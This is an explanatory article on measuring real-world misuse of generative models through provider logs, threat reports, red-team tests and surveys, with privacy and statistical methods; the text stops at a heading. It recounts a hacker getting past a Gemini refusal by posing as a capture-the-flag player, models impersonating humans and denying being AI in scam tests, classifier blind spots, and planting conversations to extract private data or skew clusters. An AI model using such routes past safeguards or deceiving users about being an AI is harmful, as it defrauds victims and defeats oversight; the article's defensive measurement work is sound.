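# Measuring Real-World Misuse of Generative Models: Usage Logs, Threat Reports, Red-Team Tests and Surveys

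## What counts as misuse and which part of it each method sees

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video or computer code. A person misuses such a model by using it to cause harm, or in a way that breaks the rules of its provider, the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it. Scammers write love letters with these systems, hackers debug malware with them, and some people make sexual images of others without their consent. It is less clear how often such misuse happens, who is responsible and how much harm follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes AI-assisted scams, blackmail and intimate imagery as well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence and severity as limited.

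### The four methods and their short history

Most of the evidence comes from four methods. Usage analysis draws on usage logs, which are a provider's records of prompts, responses and account activity. Software sorts many logged conversations into groups, and analysts publish figures only for the groups. A threat-intelligence report is a provider's account of malicious operations that its own investigators found and disrupted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on its web page *Threat Intelligence* that investigators pick up a lead from detection tools, partners or public sources, work out what the actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it is, then ban the accounts and share what they learned. Red-team estimates come from tests in which people try to get harmful help out of a model and judge from the results what a criminal could do with it. Self-report is what people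 say in surveys or interviews about their own conduct or experience.

The two methods that depend on providers are new. Public threat reporting began with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). In that post of 14 February, OpenAI, working with Microsoft, described five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia whose accounts it had closed. The groups had mostly used the accounts to look up public information, translate documents and fix code. The company's own investigators Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI was the first AI research lab to publish such reports. The other early material came from the press. For *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected 191 cases from media reports of January 2023 to March 2024, and conceded that the collection might well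 miss covert operations and less noticeable harms.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) presents Anthropic's system for usage analysis, in which a model summarises and groups conversations so that no human reviewer needs to read them, and applies it to a million chats with Claude. In January 2025 Google published "Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI", a report on its Gemini chatbot. According to a summary by the trade outlet TechTarget, state-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini during 2024 but found no novel techniques with it.

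Later reports describe bolder uses. Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence wrote that up to that January, attackers had used Gemini mostly for productivity gains. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that queries a language model while it runs. In most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI agents executed or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, so this sequence shows the most advanced activity that investigators caught rather than a trend in misuse at large.

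### Error, dual use and broken rules

Definitions of misuse differ slightly, which changes what researchers count. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Marchal and colleagues include any deliberate use that contributes to an action that *may* cause harm, so a failed fraud still counts. They also include attacks on AI systems themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) requires that the user also act against the developer's intent. Taken literally, this excludes phishing with a chatbot whose developer built it for phishing, although Google Threat Intelligence Group found a maturing market for such tools on underground forums.

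All three definitions depend on intent, which separates misuse from model error. If a chatbot invents a drug dose and a trusting patient takes it, the patient is harmed but nobody has misused the chatbot. Shah and colleagues sort risks by which party, if any, has bad intent: the user in misuse, the AI system in what they call misalignment, and neither in a mistake.

Misuse is hard to count because the text of a request often gives no sign of intent. A dual-use request is one that a defender and an attacker could make in the same words. Google's analysts describe a hacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini refused. The hacker then posed as a player in a "capture-the-flag" contest, a legitimate competition in which people practise breaking into systems, and got useful help. The analysts note that the same prompts from a real contestant "would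 be benign inquiries". The same problem arises with fraud. While tracing scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, OpenAI also found many people using its models to check whether a message they had received was a scam.

Breaking a provider's rules counts as misuse because providers ban accounts and flag conversations under those rules, but a breach may harm nobody. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, which routinely evade its access controls, and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One researcher in its report used Claude for work on part of a bacterial toxin and a protein of a haemorrhagic-fever virus, and presented the work as largely therapeutic. Anthropic banned the account for breaking its policy on supported regions, and wrote that it cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly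 technical dual-use fields.

Conversely, Marchal and colleagues found political campaigners and self-promoters whose synthetic content blurred the line between authenticity and deception without violating any terms of service. What counts as harmful is also a value judgement, as Anderljung and Hazell admit, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn. A tally of bans or flagged conversations therefore counts breaches of the rules, and usually there is no separate finding on how many of those breaches did any damage.

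### From intention to harm

Misuse unfolds over several steps. A person forms an aim, chooses a tool, makes a request, gets an answer or a refusal, and acts, and then somebody suffers harm. Anderljung and Hazell's coarser "Misuse Chain" runs from capabilities through misuse to harm, which suits their purpose of sorting possible countermeasures. The finer division is more useful for measurement because no method covers every step.

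Some workers in Southeast Asian scam compounds court strangers by text message and steer them into fake investments, an aim that is not entirely their own. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, reports interviews with 145 insiders of such compounds, who described scripts, quotas and threats of violence. Of these insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. Among the four methods, only interviews of this kind can learn a worker's aim directly. A provider has to infer it from what the worker types.

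Interviews also show which AI tools people chose, if any. One survivor described copying and pasting prepared dialogues. A provider learns of the choice only if someone picks its own model, and even then it may see only part of the operation. In 2026, Anthropic cut off a studio in China that ran a network of deceptive dating apps. The studio had used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest short replies, and an image-editing model for the portraits.

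If the worker asks ChatGPT to translate his first message, that request is the first step to appear in the provider's logs, and so the first available to usage analysis and threat intelligence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reconstructs a network, very likely based around the Cambodian town of Poipet, from requests like this one, and sorts them into the "ping" (making contact), the "zing" (stirring emotion) and the "sting" (taking the money). An analyst who sorts conversations by topic could easily file the same request under translation. Anthropic had this difficulty with the dating apps, because the instructions given to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play service and no single exchange showed either the deception or the charging of users. Investigators could recognise the fraud once they saw the whole operation.

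The logs also record whether the model answers or refuses. Red-team testers study this response directly by making the requests themselves. Gressel and colleagues found that systems from all the major vendors would impersonate a human and deny being an AI, and that three widely used content filters flagged none of their romance-scam dialogues. Such a test shows what a scammer could obtain, but not how many scammers ask.

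Next the worker sends his message on WhatsApp or Telegram, where the AI provider cannot observe him. Another company may be able to, and a lead from WhatsApp started OpenAI's investigation of the Poipet network. If no company can, researchers have to simulate this step in a trial. In one run by Gressel and colleagues, 22 participants texted for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a language model, and participants complied with its requests 46% of the time, against 18% for the human operator. This result comes from a small group under test conditions, and is better evidence of how well a model can win trust than of how many people lose money to one.

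A provider can identify the tool a scammer used from its logs, but it has to guess at how much victims lost. OpenAI calls the full financial damage in the Poipet case unknown. The scammers' own chats suggested hundreds of targets and mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify any of the losses. Surveying victims is the natural way to learn what they lost, though victims are badly placed to report how the scammer worked. Users of the dating apps had no way to tell the automated profiles from the real people mixed in with them.

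### Attempts, successes and uplift

An attempt is an act by which someone tries to carry out a harmful aim, whatever the result. Success can refer to different links in the chain, such as the model writing the worker's message or a stranger paying him. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reports that the company closed the accounts of covert propagandists who had used its services but gained no significant audience from them, so they had succeeded only at the first link. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides the end of the chain into an initial harm (the stranger pays) and its further impact (say, the debts that follow). Severity is the amount of harm that a successful attempt does.

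These quantities fit together in a simple piece of arithmetic. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their estimates of yearly damage from four factors, which in the plainest case one multiplies:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 scam groups each approach 10,000 people a year, and one in a thousand of those people pays an average of $5,000, for a total of $2.5 million a year. If a model doubles the number of people each group can approach, the harm doubles and the number of messages in usage logs roughly doubles too. If the model instead makes the messages twice as persuasive, the harm still doubles, but the logs may not change.

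The extra harm in both cases comes from uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other means available. Murray and colleagues call the first case volume uplift and the second efficacy uplift, and they add target uplift, the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims. OpenAI's 2024 post judged that GPT-4 offered hackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from public tools without AI, which could be true even if every one of those hackers used GPT-4 daily. Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm done with AI compared to without it, and tries to judge it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But its records cover only the operation that took place. Estimating what the same people would have managed without Claude requires a trial with a comparison group or an investigator's judgement.

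### Prevalence, its unit and its coverage

Prevalence is the share of a stated unit, such as messages, conversations, accounts or people, in which a behaviour occurs. Suppose a provider finds misuse in 1,000 of 10 million conversations, or 0.01%, and 1 million accounts produced those 10 million conversations. If 10 accounts were behind all the misuse, the prevalence among accounts is 0.001%. If 1,000 accounts had one such conversation each, it is 0.1%, a hundred times higher, although the share of conversations is the same. The share of conversations is the right measure for estimating how much traffic a filter would have to stop. The share of accounts gives a better estimate of the number of offenders, though one person can hold many accounts.

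The dating-app network shows how much a measure of misuse depends on what is counted. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted one operator, more than 20 apps, over 4,700 invented personas, at least 25,000 people in conversation with them and about 2.36 million messages. Each figure is a correct measure of how much misuse there was. A count alone, however, does not show how prevalent misuse is. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related breaches between March 2025 and March 2026, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many accounts were active in that period and how many offenders the company's safeguards missed.

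A prevalence also applies only to the use that the data contain. Coverage is the share of all relevant use that a data source contains, and no single provider's logs contain close to all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people can run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, outside any monitored environment. There can also be large gaps in the data from a single company. Tamkin and colleagues' published results exclude business customers and everyone who used Claude through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model. The dating-app studio used the API, so a sample drawn by those rules would have contained none of its 2.36 million messages.

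## Analysing conversations in aggregate without reading them

The conversations on a provider's servers are the best record of everyday misuse, but the provider has good reasons not to let its staff read them. Users write about their illnesses and their employers' plans. Millions of messages arrive every day, and some would distress anyone who had to review them. Tamkin and colleagues list these obstacles and add that competitors could learn about a company's customers from its published usage figures. They built Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, to address these problems.

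### From a conversation to a named cluster

Anthropic's staff can draw a sample for Clio in two ways. They can pick conversations at random, which gives short and long ones equal weight, or pick Claude's replies at random and keep the conversation around each, which favours long conversations. If people who want abusive material tend to chat at length, sampling by reply will show a larger share of abuse in the same traffic. For their main study of how people use Claude, Tamkin and colleagues sampled by conversation, drawing a million from eight days in October 2024. Analysts can also narrow a sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

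Clio then extracts "facets", which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, its number of turns or what the user wanted. Ordinary code can count the turns. For the other facets, a small, cheap version of Claude reads the transcript and answers a question about it in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out names, places and other identifying details, to be specific about anything harmful, and to "assume neither good nor bad faith".

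Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this step with WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models and agreed to share what they wrote. One user wanted a caption for a short video on why local businesses should use video marketing. Claude summarised this as a request for a social media caption about the benefits of *digital* marketing for small businesses, which is already a little broader than what the user typed.

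An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, giving similar lists to summaries with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm treats each list as a point in 768-dimensional space and divides the points into k clusters. It places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits poorly. For large samples, k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values of k secret because an abuser who knew them could estimate how much coordinated activity would be too small to show up as a cluster.

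A larger model names the clusters. For each one, it receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, then writes a short description and a title of at most ten words that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. Claude then groups the clusters under broader headings. The caption request went into a cluster about social media captions, under the top-level heading of digital marketing. A scammer's request for a caption for a fake shop could easily be placed there too.

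Before analysts see anything, the software drops every cluster that falls below a minimum number of conversations or of separate accounts. A model then rates the remaining descriptions from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody) and removes clusters that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

### How well the clusters match the conversations

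To measure Clio's accuracy on conversations whose subjects were already known, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 broad subjects, such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 subjects. It put 94% of the chats under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On another 19,488 synthetic chats about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the synthetic chats worse, and partly to overlaps between the 18 harmful subjects.

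This is good evidence that Clio can sort common topics. But the average topic in the first test accounted for one in twenty conversations, or nearly a thousand, so the test cannot show whether Clio would find a kind of misuse that accounts for ten conversations in a million.

Reviewers also checked summaries of 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. Anthropic's safety tools had flagged half of these conversations as potentially harmful. When Claude summarised a long conversation on several topics, it sometimes left out some of the user's requests and typically kept the more harmful ones, which would make harmful use look slightly more common than it is. In a larger check of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. This error hardly matters for web and mobile development, which made up more than 10%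 of Claude use, but for a misuse that makes up 0.1% of conversations, misplaced conversations could outnumber the real cases. An analyst would have to correct for them before reporting how common the misuse is.

Clio can also give each conversation a "concern score" from 1 to 5. On the 200 hand-checked conversations, Claude's ranking by concern agreed fairly closely with the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Tamkin and colleagues then compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, using 500,000 conversations in total. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

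The correlation of 0.71 shows that two automated systems broadly agree on which *kinds* of conversation are worse, but it doesn't establish how many conversations are harmful. It would have been the same if the safety classifiers had flagged a tenth as many conversations in every cluster. The comparison also relies on treating Claude's concern scores as the truth.

An audit of 5,000 conversations tested privacy at three stages of the process. A model rated about 10% of the raw conversations as identifying a person or a small group. After the conversations were summarised, the figure was about 1.5%, and every final cluster description scored 4 or 5. The auditing model had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples, many of which contained private details that the team had invented.

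### Safety runs

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio without some of these protections. They apply no aggregation thresholds or cluster audit, and they can link results to individual accounts. They also run Clio on part of the API traffic, excluding customers with zero-retention agreements. Only a small number of authorised employees see the results. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers read the flagged conversations, so the promise that nobody reads conversations applies only to research runs.

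Tamkin and colleagues describe three networks found through safety runs. In the first, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam. Accounts in the second network used an identical, elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play from Claude. Anthropic's policy forbids such content, but the company generally does not close an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. The third network consisted of several accounts reselling access to Claude.

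A classifier that judged each conversation separately would have had no reason to flag the keyword requests. Clio groups conversations by meaning. Several of the abusers varied the format of their prompts enough to get past software that looks for matching text, but Clio still grouped their conversations together.

Anthropic also uses safety runs when it does not know what to look for. It ran Clio after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and again in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning that Anthropic forbids, such as writing campaign material, rather than the disinformation the company was worried about.

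Comparing concern scores with flags also showed where Anthropic's classifiers went wrong. They often flagged requests for help with job applications, perhaps because the personal details in a résumé make the request look like an attempt to track somebody. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networking, and the combat statistics of monsters in the game Dungeons & Dragons, but they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

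Treating the flags as a count of misuse would therefore tend to overstate hacking and understate sexual content. These errors would not cancel out, because they affect different kinds of use. A missed flag also does not mean that the user got what they wanted, since Claude may have refused.

All of this makes safety runs far better than research runs at catching offenders. But Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many accounts or conversations were involved, so outsiders learn from these runs only that certain kinds of misuse exist.

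### OpenAI's fixed labels

For OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and colleagues had a model sort messages into 24 topics chosen in advance. The researchers never saw the messages. They sent pre-approved queries to a secure environment that returned results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to a summary from the United Nations University, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

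In February 2026, OpenAI extended this work into Signals, a regularly updated public dataset (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes how the company produced the figures for July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI drew 100,000 conversations from each month, used a tool to remove identifying information, and separated the messages from the accounts. A small model, GPT-5 mini, then labelled each message, with up to ten earlier messages as context. To check the labels, OpenAI compared the model's labels with human ones on WildChat conversations. It then added random noise to the published statistics.

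Fixed labels mean the same thing every month, so a change in one label's share is easier to interpret than a change between two Clio runs, because each run produces its own clusters. But fixed labels only cover the categories their designers chose. Signals covers adoption, work use and conversation topics, and has no category for misuse.

A misuse label would not solve the problem, because the sample leaves out many of the people a study of misuse would most need to count. OpenAI excluded business traffic, users who had opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and everything from accounts that had been deactivated or banned. These exclusions are sensible for a study of the economy, but they remove more misuse from the dataset as OpenAI catches more offenders, so even a perfect classifier would find too little of it.

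Outsiders cannot check either company's categories against the conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella make this complaint in their own *How people use ChatGPT*, and work instead from the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which contain 202,590 conversations. Researchers can reread these conversations, but probably few fraudsters would contribute theirs to such a collection.

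### Opening the system to outside researchers

In 2026 Anthropic let external researchers use its data to study their own questions. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes the pilot, which Anthropic believes produced the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by external researchers. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people divide work with Claude. Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how users feel during conversations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much time coding agents save. None of the three groups set out to measure misuse, but some of their clusters described it.

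Each group wrote questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and the researchers received only cluster descriptions and tallies. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) states that the samples contained no Team, Enterprise or API traffic. It adds that METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and included only consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. People who use Claude Code to break into computers have a reason not to agree, so the sample may underrepresent them.

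Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before handing it over. They passed on most of those that described misuse and held back the ones that revealed *how* users had got around the safeguards. The shares that they redacted or removed were small:

| Partner | Conversations sampled | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | about 250,000 from Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
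| Oxford | about 250,000 from Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | about 250,000 from Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The last column does not measure the prevalence of misuse. It omits most clusters about misuse, because Anthropic shared them, and a cluster that describes a trick for evading safeguards may also contain conversations in which nobody used the trick. The Oxford figures leave out another question, whose results Anthropic withdrew completely because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

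Badly phrased questions are a serious problem for this method because nobody can read the conversations to see what went wrong. Anthropic's own teams revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

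Public datasets can be especially misleading about misuse. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a website where people compare models, they found a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Visitors to that site often want to test what a model will do, so the size of the cluster is weak evidence of how often people ask for such material in ordinary use.

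### "Assume the worst"

Anthropic warned its partners, in written guidance on interpreting the clusters, that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. This is partly because the prompts combine instructions to be neutral about users' motives with a remark that clusters which clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". Anthropic wanted a tool that would bring real harms to its attention, so it favoured recall (also called sensitivity, the share of true cases that a system finds) over precision (the share of its findings that are true). A system tuned this way misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms.

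Claude can also make conversations seem more harmful than they are. When asked to describe possible harms in a conversation, it tends to name one, however minor, and the cluster's title can then exaggerate the harms in the summaries. In Anthropic's examples, legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats becomes "overconfidence". Titles tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so the typical conversation may be milder than the title suggests.

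If a researcher asks what is wrong with each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong with all of them, even those with no problems. Anthropic strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions. It recommends adding an explicit "nothing notable" option or first using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations.

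Cluster sizes are as unreliable as cluster names. Slight differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one activity across several clusters, and two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but each conversation is assigned to only one cluster. Anthropic concludes that the clusters "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence of different harms". To measure prevalence, it recommends classifiers with fixed categories, much like OpenAI's, and would use the open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains.

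The 2024 validation study tested questions about the topic of a conversation. It did not test questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and Anthropic tells researchers not to cite the study's accuracy figures in support of those questions. A cluster with an alarming title is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but reporting its size as the rate of some harm goes beyond what its producers think it can support.

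### Why rare misuse disappears

Clio's clusters are not an upper limit on misuse, because Clio loses rare cases as well as exaggerating others. Anthropic has not published its minimum cluster size, but suppose it is 50 conversations. In a sample of 250,000, an activity could then have its own cluster only if it appeared in at least one conversation in 5,000. An activity that appears in one conversation in 100,000 would turn up two or three times in the sample. Those conversations would either join a larger cluster with a more general title or end up in a cluster too small to publish.

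Anthropic sometimes merges small clusters to reach the threshold, which keeps the conversations in the totals but hides what they were about, including any misuse.

The minimum number of accounts can also hide heavy misuse by a few accounts. A fraudster who holds 10,000 conversations through two accounts may do more harm than hundreds of people who each try something once. In a research run, a cluster containing only his conversations would be dropped for having too few accounts, even though it has more than enough conversations. A safety run has no such minimum and could detect him.

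Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential patterns, such as a single example of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

The two biases affect different things, so they may not cancel out. Published clusters make mild, common behaviour, such as giving legal guidance without a warning, look worse than it is, and they omit work on a weapon, which might happen in a handful of conversations a year. Someone who ranked dangers by the size and tone of these clusters would put too much effort into the mild behaviour and none into the weapons work.

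### Privacy as a limit on the method

The thresholds are meant to protect users. Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic had the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London test how well they did so. The lab's testers had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the company's list of privacy harms to look for. They could not identify any user or find any of the listed harms. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not regard this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. The higher minimum will exclude more rare activities, including rare misuse, from the published data.

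In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) test whether an attacker can add his own conversations to the traffic to make a cluster description reveal something about another person. They built a local copy of Clio and filled it with about a thousand WildChat conversations and made-up medical chats. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom and wanted to learn the disease. They report that in a copy running on Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models, he could extract the disease from up to 65% of the chats with almost no mistakes. In a copy running on Claude models, the best attack named the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone.

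The risk fell as the sample grew. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the attacker could learn the disease from the Claude version in only 2% of chats, but in those he could be sure of his answer. The model that audits privacy did not help. In its main test, it approved all 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had confidently inferred a disease. This is a strong reason to doubt the perfect scores in Anthropic's audit of 5,000 conversations, which also used a model as the judge and did not test against an attacker.

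Anthropic had considered the risk of planted conversations in its August appendix and judged it remote. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected at random from an enormous volume of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review. Anthropic calls the attack possible, but "far out of proportion to the reward". It also argues that a dishonest researcher could do little, because researchers do not run the queries or see any conversations.

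Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this defence, because an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, may know a study's design in advance, and anyone can see the result in the published clusters. They think neither the audit nor Anthropic's list of threats accounted for such a person. In their view, the system's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it is to insert very large numbers of conversations, and they point out that Anthropic's own threat reporting describes malicious actors doing this routinely. They want auditors to assume an attacker stronger than the most likely one.

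The experiment shows that Clio's automated layers cannot be relied on to stop a leak once hostile conversations are in the sample. It is still unknown how often an outsider could get enough of them into a real sample, because the researchers put theirs directly into the data and never attacked the live system. The same uncertainty affects measurements of misuse, since someone could plant conversations to make a topic look bigger than it is. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but dismisses it on the same practical grounds.

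There is a way to get a guarantee that does not depend on how clever the attacker is. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a system from Google Research, rebuild the Clio process around differential privacy. (Peter Kairouz is an author of both *Urania* and *Cliopatra*.) The idea is that the published output should be almost as likely whether or not any one conversation is in the data. Formally, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible outputs E, the system M must satisfy

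Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If we ignore the tiny allowance δ, a single conversation can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most about 7 when ε is 2, and about 22,000 when ε is 10. Urania provides this privacy by adding random noise when it forms clusters, counts their members and tallies keywords from a fixed list. The model that writes the descriptions receives only the keywords.

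Urania's formal privacy protection removes much of the detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified Clio without formal privacy. With ε at 10 for the clustering step, Urania recovered 72% of the topics. At 2 it recovered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. They suspect that the noise systematically removes certain types of conversation, but could not determine which. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so a person who has had fifty conversations gets weaker protection.

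Google has since applied Urania to real requests for its Nano Banana image generator, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Losing small topics may be acceptable in a study of broad trends, but it is much harder to accept in a study of misuse, because a guarantee that hides any single conversation will also hide one about a weapon.

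## Estimating how common a rare misuse is

To estimate how common a misuse is, a provider can take a random sample of conversations and have a classifier label each one as misuse or not. The classifier is usually a language model that answers a fixed question. Anthropic recommends this method over its clustering pipeline for measuring prevalence. The share of conversations flagged can differ from the true prevalence because the classifier misses some misuse and flags some harmless conversations. When the misuse is rare, harmless conversations can far outnumber real cases among those flagged.

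### From flags to a rate

Sensitivity is the share of misuse cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flags that are correct and, unlike the other two, depends heavily on how common the misuse is.

Suppose 0.05% of conversations involve fraud and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. A million conversations then contain 500 cases of fraud, of which the classifier flags 400. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,500 harmless conversations, which is nearly 5,000. In total it flags about 0.54% of conversations, and only about 7% of its flags are right. Reporting the flag rate as the prevalence would overstate the fraud almost elevenfold.

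The error can also go the other way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate from an imperfect AI judge is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For the fraud classifier, the error changes direction at a true rate of about 2.4%. Most kinds of serious misuse are probably much rarer than that, so raw flag rates will usually overstate how common they are unless the classifier is far more specific than this one.

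Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with screening tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease, and gave a correction. It starts from the fact that every flag is either a true case that the classifier caught or a harmless one that it got wrong:

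flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flag rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the fraud example, the unrounded flag rate is 0.53975%. The formula gives (0.0053975 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0005, which is the correct 0.05%.

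Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that when J is 0, the flags contain no information about the true rate, so no correction is possible.

### Small errors in specificity

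The provider never knows the classifier's error rates exactly. If the specificity is really 99.4% and the provider assumes 99.5%, the classifier flags 0.64% of conversations, and the formula counts the extra false alarms as fraud. The corrected estimate is then about 0.18%, three and a half times the true rate. If the specificity is really 99.6%, the estimate is about −0.08%. The provider can tell from a negative rate that one of the assumed figures is wrong, but 0.18% is plausible enough that the error could go unnoticed.

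Errors in sensitivity bias the estimate less. If the classifier catches 60% of fraud instead of the assumed 80%, the estimate is 0.037%, which is a quarter too low.

Medical studies have the same problem. Edwards and colleagues applied the correction to 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve (5.3%) tested positive, and the correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the specificity estimate came from a validation study that included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected figure had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure itself.

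Even a much better test can leave a low rate uncertain. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* discusses an early study of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. The test had an estimated specificity of 99.5%, with a plausible range of 98.8% to 99.8%. One reanalysis estimated that between 0.27% and 3.21% of residents had antibodies, and another estimated between 0% and 2.1%.

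A provider can narrow the range by having people label more conversations, but it may need many of them. Suppose the provider in the fraud example wants to estimate the true rate to within a quarter of its value, with 95% confidence. Measuring the classifier's specificity precisely enough would take about 1.9 million hand-labelled harmless conversations. Reviewers could reach the same accuracy without the classifier by counting fraud in a random sample of about 123,000 conversations. In this example, the classifier saves labour only if its specificity is above roughly 99.97%.

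Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then putting the remaining effort into whichever kind of error contributes more uncertainty. For a rare misuse, that means labelling almost only harmless conversations. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give a confidence interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be adequate for a model's test score, but it is useless for estimating a rate of 0.05%.

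### When the sample contains no cases

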